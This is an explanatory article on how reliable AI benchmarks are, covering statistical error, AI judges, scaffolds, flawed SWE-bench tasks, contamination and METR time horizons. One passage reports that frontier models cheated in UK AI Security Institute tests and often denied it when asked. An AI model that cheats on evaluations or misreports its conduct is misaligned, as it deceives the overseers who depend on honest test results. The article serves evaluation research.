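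This result probably makes the ranking look less reliable than it was. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so had to treat the models' errors as independent. Chandrahas acknowledges that this can only overstate the number of insignificant gaps. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, all three gaps would probably have been significant. The correction also doesn't account for differences in how the companies behind the nine models ran the test, and the original table doesn't establish whether there were any.

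### When an AI system does the grading

Miller's formulas don't account for grading error. This is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but many newer tests use a language model as a judge, and another judge might give different marks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much uncertainty this adds. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times what a typical report would show. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Messing for a lower range, 40% to 60%.

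In the safety test, three judge models rated 141 answers from four models. Terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while the main effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. The judges agreed on most answers but disagreed on a few borderline ones, for example over whether a refusal was firm enough.

More data can make this problem worse. Messing used AI judges to simulate votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. With 2,000 comparisons, a 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt contained the average verdict of all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around a single judge's opinion. On the safety test, using three judges and three prompt wordings would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times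 the cost, would reduce it only slightly further.

Messing's figures don't apply to every benchmark. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. The corrected intervals are also wider than necessary for someone who cares only about the verdict of one fixed panel of judges. And a judge's quirks partly cancel out when the same judge compares two versions of a model. Kaplan, who tested models before and after extra training, found that most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge. An absolute safety score from a single AI judge therefore deserves more doubt than a change in that score.

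### How the setup changes the score

Two testers can get different results from the same model on the same benchmark if they set it up differently. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that four popular software packages used different prompts and temperatures even for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test. Across various settings, the average score of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, ranged from 74% to 80%.

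The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributed this range to the configuration. Epoch AI itself concluded more cautiously that the differences were not statistically significant on 198 questions, where one standard error is about 3 points. Scores varied about as much when the setup stayed the same. For a modern model on a simple test, the exact prompt probably matters little.

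The choice of prompt can still matter if it interferes with grading. In Messing's MMLU experiment, one extra prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Messing excluded that prompt. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

Scaffolds have a much larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Differences this large are several times the gap that a careful paired comparison needs to tell two models apart, so readers can't use scores from different scaffolds to rank closely matched models. Giving every model the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but it may understate what a model can do in the product its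 developer designed for it. Someone who wants to know the limits of current AI should therefore look at each model's score with its best scaffold.

Messing found a similar problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a computer's command line. The leaderboard's intervals reflected only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Models far apart in the ranking may still differ clearly.

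Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reported that the computing setup alone can shift scores on agentic coding tests by several points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models. An agent may fail a task because it ran out of time or memory. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method by first running the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than the last.

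Many companies host copies of the same open model, and its score can depend on which host is tested. When Epoch AI ran the same models through different hosts, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with two hosts and below 40% with two others, according to figures The Decoder took from Epoch AI's charts. These differences are a poor measure of the model's knowledge, because some hosts refused requests due to traffic limits and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong, a stricter rule than it uses for its own published scores. It found that hosts had more trouble with newer models, so an independent test in the days after a release may underestimate an open model. A low score on a particular host is still useful to anyone planning to use that host.

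Companies also change their methods from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on GPQA, and that most of the SWE-bench Verified scores in one table for Claude Opus 4.6 were not comparable with each other. Averaging more trials reduces the effect of luck on a score but doesn't favour the model, as picking the best trial would. Changes to the tools or the set of tasks can raise or lower the score.

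### One good answer or every answer right

An average score also doesn't show how a model's errors are spread. Suppose two models both score 97%, but one always fails the same 3% of questions while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question. If each has to answer every question correctly four times in a row, the first still scores 97% but the second drops to 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Users can learn which kinds of questions to keep away from the first model, but they can't predict which ones the second will fail.

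Psychologists check the consistency of their tests in two ways, and *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies both to AI. *Test-retest reliability* is whether the same question gets the same answer when asked again. *Parallel-forms reliability* is whether different versions of a question, meant to measure the same thing, get matching results.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The benchmark has 544 easy questions, in 136 families of four variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts.

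The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the strict family measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five reached 100% on a measure that allows retries, so they could solve every family, though not every time. Weaker models were far less consistent, and one passed only 18.6% of the families. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

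Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd. The exam therefore leaves out easy questions that every model always answers correctly, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliably these models handle everyday questions. The selection also makes the test harder for models that resemble those five. The result is good evidence that single-try scores can hide inconsistency, but weaker evidence about how common it is in ordinary use.

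The ranking is also less certain than it would be with 544 independent questions. The questions come in 136 families of related variants, and only the families are independent, so a score of 86% has a standard error of up to 3 points. The exam's confidence intervals allow for this, because the researchers calculated them by redrawing whole families at random 10,000 times (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

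The score to look at depends on what happens when the model is wrong. A company that uses a model to sort 10,000 customer emails, and can tolerate a few mistakes, needs the single-try score. At 97% accuracy it should expect about 300 misfiled emails, however the errors are spread. When answers are easy to check, the best of several attempts matters more. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run a model ten times and keep a version that works, so a model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts will produce a working program 97% of the time. Similarly, a low average score on a dangerous ability is little reassurance, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

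An agent's worst-case performance matters when nobody checks the work or a single failure has serious consequences. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without an error only 54% of the time. Its success rate will be higher if it notices and repairs its mistakes, and may be lower if early mistakes spoil later steps. Before relying on a high single-try score, a hospital or bank should ask for results from repeated runs of its own tasks, including runs with small changes in wording.

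## Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Repeated runs and longer tests reduce random error, but they can't correct a programming test that fails correct programs. SWE-bench Verified turned out to have this fault, even though OpenAI had created it to get rid of faulty tasks. Companies used it as the standard measure of AI coding ability for about 18 months.

### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source projects written in Python. A model gets the text of a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The changed code must then pass every test in two sets that the model never sees. One set checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works.

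SWE-bench grades a model's fix with tests that the project's developers wrote to check one particular fix, so other correct fixes could fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which the bug report described only a setting that had no effect. To pass, the model's fix had to display a warning in the exact words that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

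To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest. Its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the original. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

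The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. To find out whether the models or the test were the cause, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each task, and that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults.

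In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a program that gave the function another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three that the original programmer had fixed together. Another 5.1% had other problems.

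The 59.4% figure applies only to those 138 difficult tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of all the tasks had errors, so the audit found roughly two or three times as many. The true share may be higher, because some of the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may have tests that are too lenient. Those tests are unlikely to be too strict, since o3 kept passing them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

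If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest score a model could earn fairly would be about 84%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points of the model's score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software, so it had probably learned about the change in training.

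OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, over 15 turns, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI went further and concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. It stopped reporting the scores in February 2026.

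### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including 18 private projects belonging to start-ups. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the company took the public tasks from projects with licences that restrict reuse, which made it less likely that AI developers had trained on them. The best model at the time solved 23.3%.

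*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Anthropic's Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the feature they were meant to test. In one task, people were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. Another task used tests from a version of the software that still had a bug, so a correct program would fail.

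OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* confirmed the problem in July 2026, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and found 200 broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. In one case described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for a single space, but the hidden test required two.

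Meanwhile, the best score on the public tasks had risen to 80.3% in eight months, which is suspiciously high. Both reviews found that roughly a quarter of the tasks could reject correct programs, not counting those broken mainly because their tests were too lenient. If those tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 77%. The best model must therefore have passed some of them, by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original solution. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their own SWE-bench Pro scores.

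Faulty tasks can't explain the whole rise, though. Even if the earlier model had failed every task that the engineers called broken and the later one had passed them all, those tasks would account for only 34 of the 57 points. At least 23 points came from the other tasks, although memorisation and better scaffolds may have helped there too. A score on the sound tasks alone would be more informative, but outsiders can't calculate one because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in either audit.

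### Contamination and cheating

*Contamination* means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data or in sources it can look up during the test. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as *cheating* when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or takes an action the rules prohibit.

A model whose training data contained a test's answers may repeat them from memory without breaking any rule, and its developer may not know about this contamination. A model can cheat even on a new test, for instance by tampering with the program that grades it. Contamination and cheating overlap when an agent finds the answer during the test. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and gives SWE-bench Verified as an example.

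New or private questions are the main remedy for contamination. Researchers can also compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks, which found that performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the training data. Some of that difference may arise because common problems are often easier.

To guard against cheating, testers have to restrict what the model can reach and read the records of what it did. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off internet access and deletes the later history of each project, where the human solution would be. The AI Security Institute used a language model to search the records of its tests for cheating. It treats the rates it found as minimums because the language model may miss some cases. All five leading models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, according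 to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked them afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, so asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check.

Even testers who know how often a model cheats can't work out exactly how often it would succeed without cheating. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks, but cheats on 20 tasks and passes all of those. It passes the other 60 without cheating, and it might have solved some or all of the 20 without cheating too, so its true success rate is between 60% and 80%.

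### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the official answers usually make models look worse than they are. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when they checked with the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected them, Astra's answers were right in every one of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

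Rechecking only a model's failures can bias its score upwards, because nobody looks for wrong answers that happened to match a wrong key. This probably matters little here, because most answers were long decimals or sequences of numbers that a model could hardly match by accident. Chance adds more uncertainty, since each model took the test only once. With one failure in 50 problems, Astra's true accuracy on similar problems could be as low as about 89%.

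Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model is right half the time, about 52% of its answers will be marked wrong, and only one in twenty of those will actually be correct. If it is right 98% of the time, about 7% will be marked wrong, and roughly 70% of those will actually be correct. The 5% figure is plausible. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports on a study that found as many as one in twenty benchmarks invalid, apparently counting individual questions as benchmarks.

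Chandra and colleagues suspect that inaccurate grading also affects other physics benchmarks, because the models scored higher on their problems than on some existing tests, even though the new problems looked harder to the researchers. They note that their problems apply known methods to new cases, so the test measures skill at calculation, not whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or change direction when a problem proves too hard.

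### Whether tests with the same name agree

A benchmark may not measure the quality it is named after, even if its tasks are sound and the model being tested is honest. This is the problem of construct validity, and benchmark creators have mostly neglected it. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few offered rigorous evaluations.

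Psychologists have two standard checks for whether a test measures what it is meant to. Tests of the same quality should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and tests of different qualities should agree less (*discriminant validity*). For example, two anxiety questionnaires should identify mostly the same people as anxious. If one of them agrees better with a reading test than with the other questionnaire, it may be measuring how well people understand the questions.

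Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 56 AI benchmarks using results from 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and excluded four on which the models scored too much alike and four with formatting problems. They then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. TecnoAndroid reported that the study, which involved Stanford researchers, was due to appear at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in October 2026.

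Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, but their rankings were largely not distinct from those of benchmarks with other labels. Reasoning tests, for example, often correlated with knowledge tests as strongly as with each other. Among safety benchmarks for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, the correlations between tests with the same label were often close to zero or negative.

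How a test was scored also affected the rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Tests that used an AI judge tended to agree with each other whatever they were supposed to measure.

The clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right choice is that the question can't be answered. A model that relies on stereotypes might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. A prejudiced model can also pass if it recognises the trick, as Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who co-wrote the study, pointed out to TecnoAndroid.

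The rankings fit this explanation. BBQ's average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning tests than with other bias tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), which uses a different method to examine individual questions, gives the example of a BBQ question that tests for age bias but also requires a model to keep track of who is who. This matters because, as Desai and colleagues found, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score companies report for a new model.

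BBQ may still have something to do with bias, because more capable models may really be less biased, and the study didn't separate general ability from specific skills. Low agreement between safety tests is also hard to interpret, because "bias" covers many kinds of behaviour and two good tests of different kinds needn't agree. Either way, a good result on one bias or refusal test doesn't show how a model would do on the others.

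The method can also confirm that a test is distinctive. Benchmarks for over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, ranked models in nearly the opposite order to benchmarks for refusing harmful ones. Their creators had expected this, since an overcautious model does well on tests of refusing harmful requests and badly on tests of over-refusal.

The second Stanford study, as TecnoAndroid describes it, concerns safety tests translated from English. Attacks that fail in English sometimes succeed in other languages, which may mean the model's safeguards are weaker there. But a poor translation can also change a question or make it harder. A single score doesn't separate these causes, so the researchers propose estimating the difficulty of the request, the model's general robustness and the gap between languages separately.

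### What a GPQA score supports

Stanford HAI's three questions cover what is claimed, what is tested and whether the two match. They work well on GPQA, the science benchmark that Anthropic labelled "graduate-level reasoning". Experts with PhDs answer only about 65% of its questions correctly. The table summarises how the guide rates three claims that people draw from high scores. The guide describes these ratings as subjective.

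| Claim | Support from GPQA | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly good | Guidance on how to interpret the scores |
| The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Partial | Questions from fields such as medicine and engineering, and answers in the model's own words |
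| The model has general graduate-level reasoning | Very little | Other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles, and a comparison with real graduate exams |

All three rows use the same test and differ only in how well it matches the claim. A buyer can give a GPQA score considerable weight when choosing a model to help with chemistry questions, but needs other evidence when choosing one to design experiments.

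Desai and colleagues' results make the third claim harder to defend on the basis of one benchmark. If knowledge tests and reasoning tests rank models in much the same way, readers can't tell from a high score whether a model has knowledge or reasoning ability. But the score is more useful for prediction, because a model that does well on one capability benchmark will probably do well on many others, whatever their names.

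Current models may well have the ability in the third row, and some tests come much closer to measuring it than GPQA does. A model that completes 49 of TheoPhysEval's 50 unpublished physics calculations has to find a method, adapt it and carry it through, without answer options. That result is therefore stronger evidence of graduate-level reasoning in physics than any GPQA score, though it covers only one science.

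### Rankings and scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of the usual criticism of benchmarks, including that researchers tune models to the test and that results don't transfer to the real world. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that they must in some sense have worked, because AI has made real progress, mainly through competition on them.

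The best example is ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on it by a wide margin, which helped start the boom in deep learning, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Researchers reused the same public test images for years, although statisticians advised keeping them secret.

Hardt admits that this is hindsight, which doesn't show that other methods would have done worse or that benchmarks will keep working. His more specific explanation is that rankings carry over from one test to another much better than scores do. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes the main evidence. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Hardt adds that researchers also trained the main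 models of that era on a deliberately different and messier set of images, called ImageNot, and got the same ranking.

A faulty benchmark can still rank models correctly if its faults affect every model equally, but it may not if they help some models more than others. Suppose 16.4% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, as the SWE-bench Verified audit suggested, and that model A can solve 90% of the sound tasks and model B can solve 80%. They score 75.2% and 66.9%, so both scores are too low but A is still ahead. Now suppose B has memorized the original solutions to half of the impossible tasks. Its score rises to 75.1%, and A's lead almost disappears.

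Contamination is a fault of the second kind and one reason Hardt doubts that the stability of the ImageNet era will last. ImageNet researchers trained their models on the same images, while today's developers train on different collections of web text and rarely disclose what is in them. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. Outsiders can't easily do this when a company keeps its model closed.

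Adding weak models to a ranking that combines many tasks can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard uses average rank, and model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then join. They finish last on the two tasks A won, but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its average worsens to 2, while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither model has changed.

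Recent results suggest that large gaps between language models are more likely than small ones to persist when the test changes. In TheoPhysEval, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came third out of five both with and without internet access, well behind the two leaders. But two Chinese open models swapped places. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat GLM 5.3 by 27 problems to 21 with internet access and lost by 25 to 26 without it, largely because GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems. For safety, Desai and colleagues found near-zero correlations between benchmarks with the same label, so even a clear ranking on one may not hold on another.

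Many decisions need more than a ranking. Koyejo compares benchmarks to a compass, which only has to point researchers in the right direction, and contrasts this with a certificate that a system is ready for use. A developer choosing between two training methods only needs to know which is better, and a wrong choice usually wastes some time and computing power. A hospital needs to know how often a system will be wrong, because the best of five models may still be too unreliable to use, and patients will suffer if it is. The hospital can run a trial first, but a regulator often has to set the passing score in advance, and companies will then train their models to reach it.

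## Trend lines drawn through test results

Scores on a single benchmark make a poor long-term trend line, because they can't go above 100% and each new test has its own scale. METR gets around this by converting test results into human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it runs for two hours.

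### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, on its tasks. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's figure instead.

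Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with lengths from about a second to 30 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits an S-shaped *logistic curve* to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the results, with less weight on each task from a large family. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

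80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 roughly reproduce METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. A model with these values would complete 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours.

Because the curve is so shallow, a small error in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the model completed 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its 50% horizon would be nearly 17 hours. At 45%, it would be less than 9 hours.

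METR estimates the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means redrawing its data at random many times, with repeats allowed. Each time, it draws task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and fits a new curve. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. Under version 1.1, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or about 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. METR's trend line also includes the leading models released between these two, and gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

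### How far one estimate can move

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR examined how much the estimates depend on choices in the analysis. METR had just corrected a mistake in its calculation, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The estimated horizons also depend on the choice of curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the fitted curve. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

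About 15% of the tasks are public, so models could have seen them in training. Leaving these out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects the 40% drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a result.

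The human times are noisy too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR's times for the longest tasks are therefore probably too long, for the same reason that a top score tends to overstate the winner's ability. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although Barry couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. METR's confidence intervals don't account for this error.

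Leaving out the public tasks and applying the noise correction lowers Opus 4.6's estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes. This is less than half the published figure and about equal to the lower end of the published interval, 5.3 hours.

A correction can also raise the estimates. METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

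### A new set of tasks changes the trend

In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for the strongest models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks.

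The new tasks also made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates for older models fell and estimates for newer ones rose, although the models themselves hadn't changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that there was no strict rule for selecting them.

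The period the line covers matters even more. The table starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, at each of METR's doubling times.

| Period covered | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | One-month horizon at the version 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 | July 2028 |
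| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The long-run line averages over more models, which is an advantage, but it will be slow to reflect a real acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, ran into this problem. In January 2026 she started from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already looked much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

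### When models outgrow the test

METR needs some tasks that a model usually fails to find the task length at which its success rate drops below 50%. By spring 2026 it was running out of such tasks. It estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added the model to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

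The Mythos result is good evidence that the model was much more capable than those of 2025, but poor evidence about whether it was twice as capable as Opus 4.6 or only slightly better, since the two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgement. Capabilities that are easy to check were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The results were weaker where success is harder to define. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be because developers train models heavily on problems whose answers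 a computer can check, and such training is harder to apply to judgement.

METR has also tried measuring progress in money. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI is cheaper, and above it the human is. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of time on each 1% gain in speed, but calls this figure very uncertain. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. This kind of test gives credit for partial progress and remains useful after a model first succeeds at it. But the result comes from a single project that people had already optimised heavily.

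### Objections to the time horizon

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the 50% threshold because it allows half the attempts to fail and the chart doesn't address reliability. METR agrees that a 50% horizon doesn't show which jobs to hand over to AI. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

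METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In the example above, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, a gap of 3.3 doublings. If both double every 131 days, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 14 months after the 50% horizon does. So Marcus's objection matters a lot for deciding what to delegate today, but less for estimating how fast models are improving.

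METR expects the same trend at higher levels of reliability, but it hasn't measured this. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, estimated in a January 2026 post for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

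A second common objection is that the tasks cover too little of what people do. METR has repeated the exercise in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't show what a model can do in an office job.

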